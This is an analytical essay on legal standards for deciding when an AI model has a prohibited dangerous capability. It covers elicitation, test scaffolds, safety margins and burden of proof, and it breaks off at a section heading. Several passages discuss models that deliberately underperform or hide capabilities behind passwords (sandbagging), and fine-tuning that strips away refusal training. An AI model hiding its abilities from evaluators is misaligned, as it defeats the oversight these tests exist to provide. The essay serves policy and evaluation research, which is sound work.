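# Demonstrated, Reasonably Elicitable or Merely Possible: Legal Standards for When an AI Model Has a Prohibited Capability

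## When a model counts as having a capability

A dangerous-capability rule is a law, treaty or company policy that forbids or restricts AI models able to do some specified harmful thing, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Every such rule depends on what "able" means, which is harder to define for AI models than for most products. Developers train a language model on a vast body of data rather than programming each skill, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *Declare and Justify* that even testing sometimes fails to show this.

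Drafters can choose among three broad standards. Under the *demonstrated standard*, a model has a capability only if a test has shown it. Under the *reasonably elicitable standard*, it has the capability if a specified actor with specified resources could bring it out, whether or not anyone has. Under the *merely possible standard*, it has the capability if any method could bring it out, whatever resources that took. Some legal texts mix these standards. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose serious risks. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an overview from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses this wording alongside alternatives. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin complain in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*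 that a field of testing grew up before anyone had examined the concept of capability that its tests are supposed to measure.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a legal duty or prohibition begins. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) places it where access to the model would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. The level therefore depends on the actor. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, leaves out people with no technical training, because they could not act on the model's advice, and people skilled enough to plan an attack without it.

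A phrase like "can help an amateur build a bioweapon" is hard to turn into a number because it leaves open which weapons count and how much help is too much. Nobody can ethically run the full experiment, so testers use proxy tasks, such as exam questions on how to synthesise a pathogen. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on the threshold while they design the test, before there are results to argue over. That seems like a minimum condition of fairness for a legal rule. The discussion below assumes that a regulator has settled these questions in advance and that the threshold is a score on an agreed set of tasks.

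Some laws avoid this problem by using compute, the amount of computation used in training, as a proxy for capability. Executive Order 14110 set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A regulator can check such a figure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But capability is itself a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that better algorithms let developers train strong models below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, similarly says in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds connect more directly to hazards than compute does, and that capability is for now easier to measure than risk.

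### Elicitation, and why a failed test settles little

Elicitation is the work evaluators or users do to bring out a model's capabilities. Prompting, the form that takes the least effort, includes rewording the request, adding worked examples, and telling the model to reason step by step.

Another method is to try many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 5%, the chance is 23% for five attempts and more than 99% for a hundred. The same model would therefore fall well below a 50% threshold with five attempts and far above it with a hundred, yet few statutes would specify the number of attempts. The arithmetic also assumes that the user can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when they have got into a server, but someone with a hundred candidate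 recipes for a pathogen would not immediately know which, if any, work. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) asks whether five attempts or a hundred would better match the time and money of the attacker a company has in mind in its policy.

Evaluators can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory or a work plan. A scaffold can let a model run the code it has written, read the error message and correct its mistake, for example. They can allow more computing time for each answer, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on additional data. Fine-tuning can give a model practice at the task in question, and it can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The second use matters for law because a refusal is easy to mistake for an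 inability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends testing versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions, because even attackers with few resources can get past the ordinary ones.

A test score means little without the method used to obtain it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI tests, states that a capability claim that doesn't describe how the model was elicited is a claim about a testing configuration.

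The methods also explain why a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that completes a task can do it, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not find the prompt, tool or training data that would have worked. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that no principled method exists for telling whether they have missed one. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. Testing that reports less ability than the model would show under better methods is usually called under-elicitation. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts the problem and responds with a safety margin, which helps only if someone knows how wide the margin has to be.

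Even a success may not show that a model has a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks that a model solves reliably from lucky guesses. Conversely, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model may fail a single item only because the wording is ambiguous. Chance also affects scores on whole tests. On a test of 100 independent questions, a model with a true success rate of 50% will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 runs out of 20. A rule with a 50% threshold should therefore specify whether the threshold applies to the observed score or the true success rate.

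Failed tests still provide some evidence of what a model can't be used to do. If a skilled team with full access to the model works hard and fails, an amateur with less skill, access and time will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart concede this for misuse by people, where evaluators need only consider what people can elicit, although they doubt that current testing is good enough. They add that the evaluators' advantage mostly disappears once outsiders hold the model's parameters. A test might therefore, in principle, set an upper limit on what an actor with limited resources can do with a model, but no test sets one for all possible methods. Much of the difference between the legal standards depends on this distinction.

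### The three standards defined

Let s(M,e) be the score of model M under elicitation method e, and let T be the threshold. A method consists of the prompts, number of attempts, scaffold, computing time, fine-tuning and the skill of the people applying them. The score is an average over many tasks, as in the formal definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), which also requires the score to hold up under small changes of wording. Under each standard, M has the capability if s(M,e) ≥ T for at least one allowed method, but the standards differ in which methods they allow.

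- **Demonstrated:** any method that someone has actually run on M.
- **Reasonably elicitable:** any method within the means of the reference actor on the reference date, run or not.
- **Merely possible:** any method at all.

The reference actor is the legally defined person or group whose skill, money, time and access set what counts as reasonable elicitation. The reference date determines which methods count as known when judging what that actor could elicit. The reasonably elicitable standard is undefined unless the law specifies both. The demonstrated standard needs only a test record. The merely possible standard needs a definition of which methods count, because unlimited fine-tuning could teach many harmless models dangerous capabilities. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires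 only through explicit training. Legislators who write "any method" into a statute have to decide whether to cover both kinds.

Any capability that has been demonstrated, or that the reference actor could elicit, is also possible, but a demonstrated capability is not always reasonably elicitable. A laboratory might spend millions of dollars and use its best engineers to get a model over the threshold by a method that the reference actor could never afford. The capability would then be demonstrated but still not reasonably elicitable. A legislature that replaces "demonstrated" with "reasonably elicitable" to cover more models will therefore also exclude some that the old standard covered.

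Of the three standards, "reasonably elicitable" is the closest to what developers say they already do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines elicitation by the effort a "motivated bad actor" would make, but says there is "no clear boundary" on how much testers should do, because something can always raise the score a little further. It considers having testers make more effort than the likely attacker would, but rejects this as too conservative. Developers' policies often describe the attacker vaguely. Zhang read the policies of twelve developers and found one that specifies a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while others use only terms like "well-resourced".

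### Two invented models

Suppose T is 50% and two models, A and B, each score 30% in their developers' tests. At release, spending $100,000 on elicitation would raise Model A's score to 55%, and spending $5 million would raise it to 80%, but nobody has tried. The same amounts would raise Model B's score to 40% and 70%. Fourteen months after release, someone publishes a new method that reaches 60% on Model B for $10,000.

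| Standard | Model A at release | Model B at release | Model B after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | No (30%) | No (30%) | Yes, once someone has run the new method on it (60%) |
| Reasonably elicitable, actor with $100,000 | Yes (55%) | No (40%) | Yes if the reference date moves forward; no if it stays at release |
| Reasonably elicitable, actor with $5 million | Yes (80%) | Yes (70%) | Yes |
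| Merely possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A regulator who sees only the developers' reports cannot tell these models apart, because both score 20 points below the threshold. Model A was under-elicited, and a better-funded test before release would have revealed its capability. Model B is a harder case. If the reference actor has a budget of $100,000, its developer could have tested the model properly and correctly reported that it was below the threshold. Over the next 14 months, the model stayed the same while better elicitation methods became available to others. The Frontier Model Forum expects this to happen, often quickly, and suggests that developers leave room for better techniques or treat their results as valid for a limited time. Even with these precautions, a court would still have to decide whether Model B was lawful on the day its developer released it.

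The result under the reasonably elicitable standard depends heavily on the choice of reference actor. If that actor's budget rises from $100,000 to $5 million, the standard covers both models at release, as the merely possible standard does. The two standards still differ in principle, but for these models a drafter who chooses a rich enough reference actor has in effect adopted the merely possible standard.

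The demonstrated standard can also cover a model that the reasonably elicitable standard does not. If Model B's developer had been unusually careful, spent $5 million before release and recorded 70%, the model would have the capability under the demonstrated standard but not under the reasonably elicitable standard, which assumes an actor with $100,000. Under the demonstrated standard, this careful developer would fare worse than the developer of Model A, who stopped at 30% and left a model that an actor with far less money could push past the threshold.

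### What the threshold triggers

Crossing a threshold can have different consequences. It may trigger a reporting duty, as it did under Executive Order 14110. It may require the developer to add safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes for its members' cyber thresholds. It may bar release or further development. Or it may matter only later, when a court decides whether a developer is liable for harm. One framework can combine several of these. Zhang describes company policies in which a lower threshold limits access to verified users and a higher one rules out public release, as when Anthropic held back its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns. Barnett and Thiergart propose a similar scheme for regulation, with "yellow lines" that call for extreme caution and "red lines" that stop development.

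There is no obvious reason to use one standard for reporting duties, bans, safeguards and liability. If a reporting duty wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer only has to fill in a form, so a legislature could accept a broad standard there, perhaps even the merely possible one. A mistaken ban destroys a useful product, which argues for a narrower standard, though a mistaken permission may be worse still if the developer then publishes the parameters and cannot take them back. Safeguards fall somewhere between reporting and bans, and since they are meant to stop actual attackers, a standard based on an actual attacker's means suits them fairly well. Liability concerns past conduct, so a court judging whether the developer of Model B behaved badly will want to know what anyone could have elicited at release, regardless of later discoveries, whereas a regulator deciding today whether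 Model B needs new safeguards has every reason to use today's methods.

### The standard and the burden of proof

A standard determines which fact matters, and a burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves that fact uncertain. It is easy to confuse the two in debates about AI rules, and the confusion is serious because the lower-bound problem means the evidence will often be inconclusive.

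Under the reasonably elicitable standard, with the $100,000 actor, Model A has the capability. But the only evidence is the developer's 30% result, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that the capability is present, it fails, and Model A goes on sale. If the developer must prove that the capability is absent, the sale is blocked, because one weak test shows very little about what a determined outsider could do. This second rule would also block a model that could never do better than 30% under any method, until its developer produced stronger evidence.

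Barnett and Thiergart propose putting the burden on the developer, which would publish the assumptions behind its tests, including the assumption that it had adequately elicited the model's abilities. Outside experts would review the justification, and development would stop if it fell short. The European Union's AI Act shifts a burden through a presumption. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The legal category is still based on capability, but the compute figure can determine who has to provide the evidence.

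The effect of each standard also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the burden is on the regulator under the merely possible standard, the regulator will usually have to find a method that works and run it, which demonstrates the capability. In practice, the broadest standard then becomes close to the demonstrated one, though a regulator might still argue from results on similar models. If the burden is on the developer, the developer must show that no method exists, which testing cannot do. The reasonably elicitable standard gives both sides a better chance. A regulator can hire a team with $100,000 and see whether it succeeds, and a developer can hire a stronger team and offer its failure as evidence. That failure is less persuasive if scores tend to rise a lot when testers try harder.

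## How much test results change with the evaluator's effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds in September 2026. The model's best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The lower score came from the Standard scaffold, which is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The higher-scoring run cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098. ARC Prize repeated the test at six settings for how much the model reasons. Scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%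 with the Provider Adapter and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard scaffold, where "low" reasoning scored worse than none.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains how a scaffold can affect scores so much. The official scaffold discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

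Readers can easily mistake a change of scaffold for a change of model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different scaffolds. Of the 92-point gap, about 55 points remain when both models use the Standard scaffold, and the other 37 come from the Provider Adapter.

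A hacking test could produce the same gap between scores as these puzzle games, and hacking is a capability that a law might prohibit. If the legal threshold were 80%, Astra would score below it in the Standard scaffold and well above it in the Provider Adapter. Any reference actor who can use OpenAI's programming interface could turn on the relevant settings, which OpenAI recommends to its customers. The reasonably elicitable standard would therefore cover the model even if its only recorded score were 62.7%.

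Researchers knew well before Astra that work done after training can raise a model's scores. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson and colleagues, made the case in 2023, and Barnett and Thiergart cite it when they warn that evaluators may not have tried every available enhancement. The paper expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. That unit would suit laws with a compute threshold. An enhancement equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute would put a model trained with 10²⁵ operations level with one trained with 10²⁶. Later work has mostly measured gains in percentage points, hours of human labour or dollars, which a regulator can't readily convert into training compute.

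### More computing time for the same model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how hacking scores change with the number of tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) allowed per attempt. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests run alongside the security company Irregular, in which AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A 50-million-token attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI cautions that its samples are too small to give exact success rates, and that it cannot precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

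A later AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, measures hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that length from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI explains that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. If a law set its threshold at attacks that take an expert a full working day, the same model would cross it only with the larger budget.

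AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit, with a simple scaffold, for some of its tests. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the time figure. These restricted tests are a sensible way to compare models, but they would be a bad way to decide whether a model is below a legal threshold.

Hacking may be unusual, since a model can run its attack and see whether it worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests of other subjects, covering mathematics, software, medicine and general expert knowledge. The models had five attempts per task under each of two feedback conditions, with between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million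 added 11.7 points on average. However, the gain varied widely between models, and the researchers used only twelve of the problems. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, increasing the budget more than 600-fold added 0.3 points.

The measured gain also depends on the number of tokens at which the comparison starts. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain on two software tests, while AISI's later post reports a rise of about 25% on the same two. The post starts from 1 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues start from the 7 million to 16 million that published tests may already allow, by which point the models have made most of their progress.

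Other evidence suggests that larger token budgets bring diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that four AI agent systems all kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but gained less from each further tenfold increase towards the end. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether models can organise scattered information, a higher reasoning setting changed GPT-5.6 Terra's average score by −1.0 points (confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7). That setting used only 12% more tokens, so the result is weak evidence of what a much larger budget would do.

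### Changes in how attempts are counted

Some reported gains come from a more generous scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers after the first and counted the best one. They also calculated results for splitting the budget of one long attempt across ten shorter ones and counting the task as solved if any of them succeeded. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The gains in the three columns overlap, so they can't be added together.

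| Test | Larger token budget | Best of repeated submissions | Any success in ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +11.7 (1M to 10M) | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 (64,000 to 5M) | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | +1.3 (7.3M to 10M) | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | +0.3 (16M to 30M) | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench | +0.3 (16,000 to 10M) | +14.2 | +28.3 |

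On HealthBench, a far larger budget barely raises scores, but counting a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds adds 28 points. Most users could not get that gain, because they could not tell which of the ten answers to trust. McFadyen and colleagues also found that models sometimes replace a correct HealthBench answer with a worse one, and that results fell on most of the tests when only the first or last submission was scored.

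Feedback also affects scores. In half of the attempts, the software told the model whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback, compared with 9.3 when the model had to judge for itself. Similarly, in *InfoOrgBench*, choosing the best of three runs by checking them against the reference answers added 4.5 points, but combining the runs by majority vote, without those answers, added only 0.5.

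A legal test should therefore count repeated attempts to the extent that the reference actor could use them. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hacker can try again and again on a program copied to their own computer, but gets far fewer chances at a login page that locks after several failures.

Their experiment also shows that a large gain can cost little. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 exercises from a hacking competition for high-school students. With one attempt at each, it solved 58%. They then spent under $36 on computing, equivalent to eight hours on a single H100 processor, and used no outside help or stronger model. The most effective method had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. This raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at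 least 81%. Part of the increase comes from allowing several attempts instead of one, but rewriting the instructions also worked better than simply trying again.

### Fine-tuning and deliberately hidden capabilities

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid abilities in models to measure how much elicitation misses. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password and compared the result with how well the models performed with it.

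Fine-tuning worked well on three of the four main tasks. For writing code and solving mathematics problems, a handful of good worked examples recovered most of the hidden ability, and sometimes one example was enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. On the fourth task, explaining errors in code, the models never reached their password-unlocked performance, however many reference examples the researchers used. Examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, also left a gap. When the researchers lacked good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, still often recovered most of the ability.

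These results favour fine-tuning as a standard part of testing, but they come from small models with about 7 billion parameters and from tasks with good examples that were easy to obtain. Evaluators would lack adequate examples for training a model that could design a weapon better than any human expert. The password locks on the tested models may also have been too easy to overcome. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that it may be harder to elicit capabilities from models that underperform of their own accord than from models with a built-in password. That study covered only ten models and one team of investigators, and it claims no general success rate for either kind.

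A higher score after fine-tuning does not show whether the capability was already latent in the model or was learned during fine-tuning. Researchers testing a password-locked model know that the ability was already there, but regulators testing an ordinary model don't know whether it was. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for distinguishing the two cases.

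### When a failed test can set an upper limit

Evaluators' failure to elicit a capability is evidence that human attackers would also fail, but only if the evaluators have at least as much skill, time and access as the attackers. A hundred full-time specialists probably have more of all three than a lone terrorist, but perhaps not more than a hostile state.

The comparison also goes out of date when someone publishes a better method, as with Model B. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can then repeat the test and restrict access if the result changes.

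The argument also depends on the model performing as well in the test as it would in an attacker's hands. Fine-tuning can give some assurance of this if the training penalises poor performance and uses tasks close enough to those in the test, and if evaluators have enough good examples or a reliable way to recognise good answers. Researchers can use experiments with hidden capabilities to check whether a method meets these conditions for an ability they already know about, but not whether the model has a higher limit that nobody has seen.

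Three of the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish concern existing models. The first is that evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm. The second is that a model that fails a proxy task also can't do the dangerous task. If a weapon can be built without the tested skill, failing the proxy doesn't rule out the dangerous ability, even with perfect elicitation. The third is that elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify this assumption for misuse by giving evaluators advantages over the public, such as fine-tuning and versions without safety training. For a model that might cause harm on its own, there are no human attackers to compare with, so evaluators would need to elicit close to the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify a claim that evaluators have done this.

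### How wide a safety margin the evidence supports

The 20-point margin of Models A and B is too narrow for a hacking test with one attempt per task and a small budget. Wei and colleagues gained at least 23 points for less than $36, a negligible sum for either reference actor in the earlier examples.

A narrower margin may be reasonable if evaluators have already used a good scaffold, allowed as many attempts as the reference actor could make, and raised the token budget until the score stopped rising. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points, so a margin of about five points, on top of the allowance for statistical error, would probably cover the gain from still more tokens. That margin would not cover the gain from a better scaffold, because McFadyen and colleagues tested only one simple design.

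If scores are still rising at the largest token budget tested, their rate of increase is more useful than a fixed margin. Suppose a model scores 26% on a hacking test with 5 million tokens and 30% with 10 million. If it continued to gain four points with each doubling, it would reach 50% at 320 million tokens. At AISI's prices, an attempt of that length would cost between $60 and $400, which an actor with $100,000 could easily afford. The projection may be too high, since *When Agents Slow Down* found that returns shrink at large budgets, but a regulator might accept an overestimate. Testing at such budgets would cost an evaluator far more than an attack would cost an attacker, because the evaluator must run many tasks several times each, while the attacker needs to succeed at only one.

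No reasonable margin could make up for a badly chosen scaffold. When ARC Prize held Astra's reasoning setting constant and changed the scaffold, the score rose by 36 to 80 points. With an 80-point allowance added to its score, even a model that scored zero would exceed the 50% threshold and fail. Regulators would do better to require evaluators to use the features that the developer recommends to its customers.

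The evidence doesn't support any particular margin for models that deliberately underperform, or for methods that nobody has invented yet. It also provides very little information about biological and chemical weapons, because none of these experiments measured how effort changes results on such tasks. AISI suspects that extra computing time helps most where a model can check its own work, which might mean smaller gains in biology than in hacking. This is a guess based on other subjects, so a developer who wants to rely on a margin for a biological test would first have to measure one on biological tasks.

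## Capability shown in testing

Under the demonstrated standard, a regulator does not need to choose a safety margin. Model A scored 30% against a threshold of 50%, so it legally lacks the capability until it reaches 50% in a test. This simplicity is much of the standard's appeal, but a drafter still has to decide which tests count.

### Which tests count

The law has to specify who may run the test, under what conditions, and how often the model must succeed. In *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation*, Chief Judge Edwards (1998) ruled on a US car safety standard that did not fully specify the test conditions. Seat belt anchorages had to withstand a pull of 3,000 pounds for ten seconds. Testers applied the pull through a metal block representing a human pelvis, but the standard did not specify where on the seat to place the block. Chrysler put it against the seat back, and its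 cars passed. A laboratory working for the regulator put it further forward, and an anchorage failed at 2,829 pounds. Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward and got a similar result. The regulator then sought a recall of about 91,000 cars.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 would cause the same problem under a statute that referred only to performance "in testing". Counting only the developer's tests would let the developer control the outcome, but if anyone's tests count, an unchecked result that a hobbyist posts online could immediately make a model unlawful. A sensible compromise would be to accept any tester's result once a body the regulator trusts has reproduced it.

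The number of successes required matters because test scores vary by chance. A model with a true success rate of 45%, tested on 100 fresh questions per run, will reach a 50% threshold in about 18% of runs. If one such run is enough, the model has a nearly nine in ten chance of meeting the threshold at least once in ten runs. The law should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and apply the threshold to the average score.

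Emissions law offers a precedent for looking at more than one result. A US appeals court upheld a recall of 1975 Chryslers that already had a certificate of conformity, because a substantial proportion of them failed the standards once in use, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chrysler Corp. v. EPA* (1980). Requiring a substantial proportion of failures is reasonable for cars because a few dirty ones do little harm. For tasks that an attacker can easily retry, such as hacking a copied program, the drafter should set a very low threshold for the success rate, and evaluators should run enough attempts to detect a rate that low.

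### The case for the standard

The case for the demonstrated standard has three premises: a company is entitled to know what the law requires, a tribunal needs a record it can inspect, and nobody should have to prove that a model lacks a capability.

Edwards reversed the Chrysler recall for lack of fair notice. A company acting in good faith must be able to identify with "ascertainable certainty" what the regulator expects. The regulator cited a 1991 notice, which presumed that cars must pass under every test condition a standard leaves unspecified, but Edwards found the notice too general. The regulator's own diagram showed the block against the seat back, and the regulator had tested cars that way.

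Model A's developer gets this kind of notice only if the law specifies the tests in advance. It then knows on the day of release that the model is below the threshold. If later tests by outsiders also count, the model's status can change whenever someone spends $100,000 and gets it to score 55%, and the developer can't know when that will happen.

Fair notice also gives less support to the demonstrated standard in particular than it first appears to. Edwards accepted that a regulator could require cars to pass with the block anywhere within a range, if the standard included or referred to that range. A reasonably elicitable standard that specifies an actor with $100,000 and a reference date would give similar notice, although developers would still have to estimate what that actor could achieve. The ruling is also limited because the regulator never alleged a safety defect, which was a separate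 ground for recall under the statute. A government worried that Model A could help someone build a weapon would be alleging something much closer to a defect.

A stronger argument for relying on tests is that they leave a record. Chrysler accepted the laboratory's measurements, so the court could focus on what the standard required. A tribunal could similarly read an AI evaluator's prompts, scaffold and logs, and have someone repeat the test. Arms treaties that depend on observed tests have the same advantage.

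For Model A, however, the record is accurate but nearly useless, because it shows only that a weak method produced a score of 30%. Developers can also influence what goes into a record. *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) reports that carmakers in the EU used to choose the firms that tested their vehicles, and that most testing took place in the carmakers' own laboratories. They could test a new car model many times before inviting the testers for the final run. An AI developer could likewise try several scaffolds and submit the lowest score. A duty to keep and disclose the results of every run would prevent this, but the record would still lack results for tests that nobody ran.

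When the developer bears the burden of proof, it is fair to object that the merely possible standard requires it to prove a negative. Model A's developer doesn't have to do that under the demonstrated standard, but it wouldn't have to under the reasonably elicitable standard either, because only the $100,000 actor matters there. This objection therefore gives no reason to prefer the demonstrated standard to the reasonably elicitable one.

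### Why a developer might choose not to look

Model A's developer could have spent another $100,000 and discovered that the model scores 55%. If the law counts only demonstrated capabilities, the developer had a financial reason not to do so.

Suppose harder testing costs c and reveals with probability q that the model crosses the threshold, and that this discovery costs the developer L in lost sales, delay and extra safeguards. Without a duty to test, testing costs the developer c + qL on average, and not testing costs nothing. Now suppose the law adds a penalty F for inadequate testing, which the regulator detects with probability d. Not testing then costs dF on average, so testing pays only if

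dF > c + qL.

Suppose a test costs $100,000 and has a 40% chance of showing that the model has a prohibited capability, in which case the developer loses $20 million. Testing then costs the developer $8.1 million on average, of which $8 million is the expected loss from finding the capability. If the regulator detects a quarter of inadequate tests, the penalty must exceed $32.4 million to make adequate testing worthwhile. If the government paid for the test, this figure would fall only to $32 million, whereas doubling the detection rate would halve it.

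A uniform penalty is also least effective on the developers that think their models are most likely to cross the threshold. With the same detection rate, a penalty of $40 million costs a developer that skips the test $10 million on average. A developer that thinks its model has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold will therefore test, but one that puts the chance at 90% would expect to lose $18.1 million by testing, so it will skip the test and risk the penalty. To persuade even a developer that is certain its model crosses the threshold to test, F would have to be slightly more than four times L. This is a reason to tie the penalty to the revenue a developer expects from the model.

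The calculation leaves out some reasons to test voluntarily. Customers may pay more for a well-tested model, and outsiders may discover what the developer missed. Suppose outsiders would find half of those crossings. Testing would then save the developer money, even without a penalty, if each outside discovery cost it more than $40.5 million, about twice what it would spend to find a crossing itself. This scenario is plausible if the discovery follows an attack and a wave of lawsuits, but less so if outsiders have too little access to run good tests.

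### Legal remedies for deliberate ignorance

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as having the knowledge that a law requires. The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, using a version sold abroad that carried no US patent markings. It hired a lawyer to look for patents but did not tell him about the copying. The lawyer found no SEB patent, and Pentalpha began supplying fryers for an American retailer's brand.

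The Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Neither negligence nor recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, is enough. The Court rejected a lower court's test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" partly because that test required no active effort to avoid knowledge. It still ruled against Pentalpha, chiefly because it could see no innocent reason for keeping the information from the lawyer. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes the decision as the first in which the Court let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, with possible consequences for every federal crime that requires knowledge.

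Model A's developer would probably not meet this test merely by stopping at 30%. A 40% chance is hard to call a high probability, and deciding not to spend more money may involve no active effort to stay ignorant. The case would be stronger if the developer's engineers had reported that scores rose steeply with a better scaffold, and managers had then hired an outside evaluator without passing on the report.

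A more basic difficulty is that willful blindness requires a fact the developer could have learned. SEB's patent existed whether or not Pentalpha's lawyer found it, but under a pure demonstrated standard an untested capability does not legally exist. A developer that avoids testing is therefore not blind to any fact that the law recognises. Willful blindness becomes useful only if the statute also gives legal weight to what the model could do in an untried test. A legislature that adds such a provision has moved some way towards the reasonably elicitable standard.

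Adverse inference has a similar limit. When a party destroys or withholds evidence, a court may infer that the evidence was unfavourable. That inference would help against a developer that had recorded 55% and deleted the logs, because testing had demonstrated the capability and only the proof was missing. Model A's developer has no such logs to produce. Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, would have allowed a broader inference, in which a jury may find knowledge when someone avoids confirming what he already believes with good reason. Even that inference concerns the developer's state of mind, and a court would still need another basis for deciding what an unrun test would have shown.

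A separate duty to test avoids these problems, because a developer breaks it by failing to test, whatever the model can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains duties of this kind. A legislature would have to say how thoroughly developers must test, which again requires a reference actor. If the duty were to test as thoroughly as an actor with $100,000 could, Model A's developer would find the 55%, and the model would have the capability under the demonstrated standard. If the developer broke the duty, it would owe the penalty, but the model would still be lawful. The legislature could deal with that by making adequate testing a condition of release.

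### Defeat devices and on-road tests

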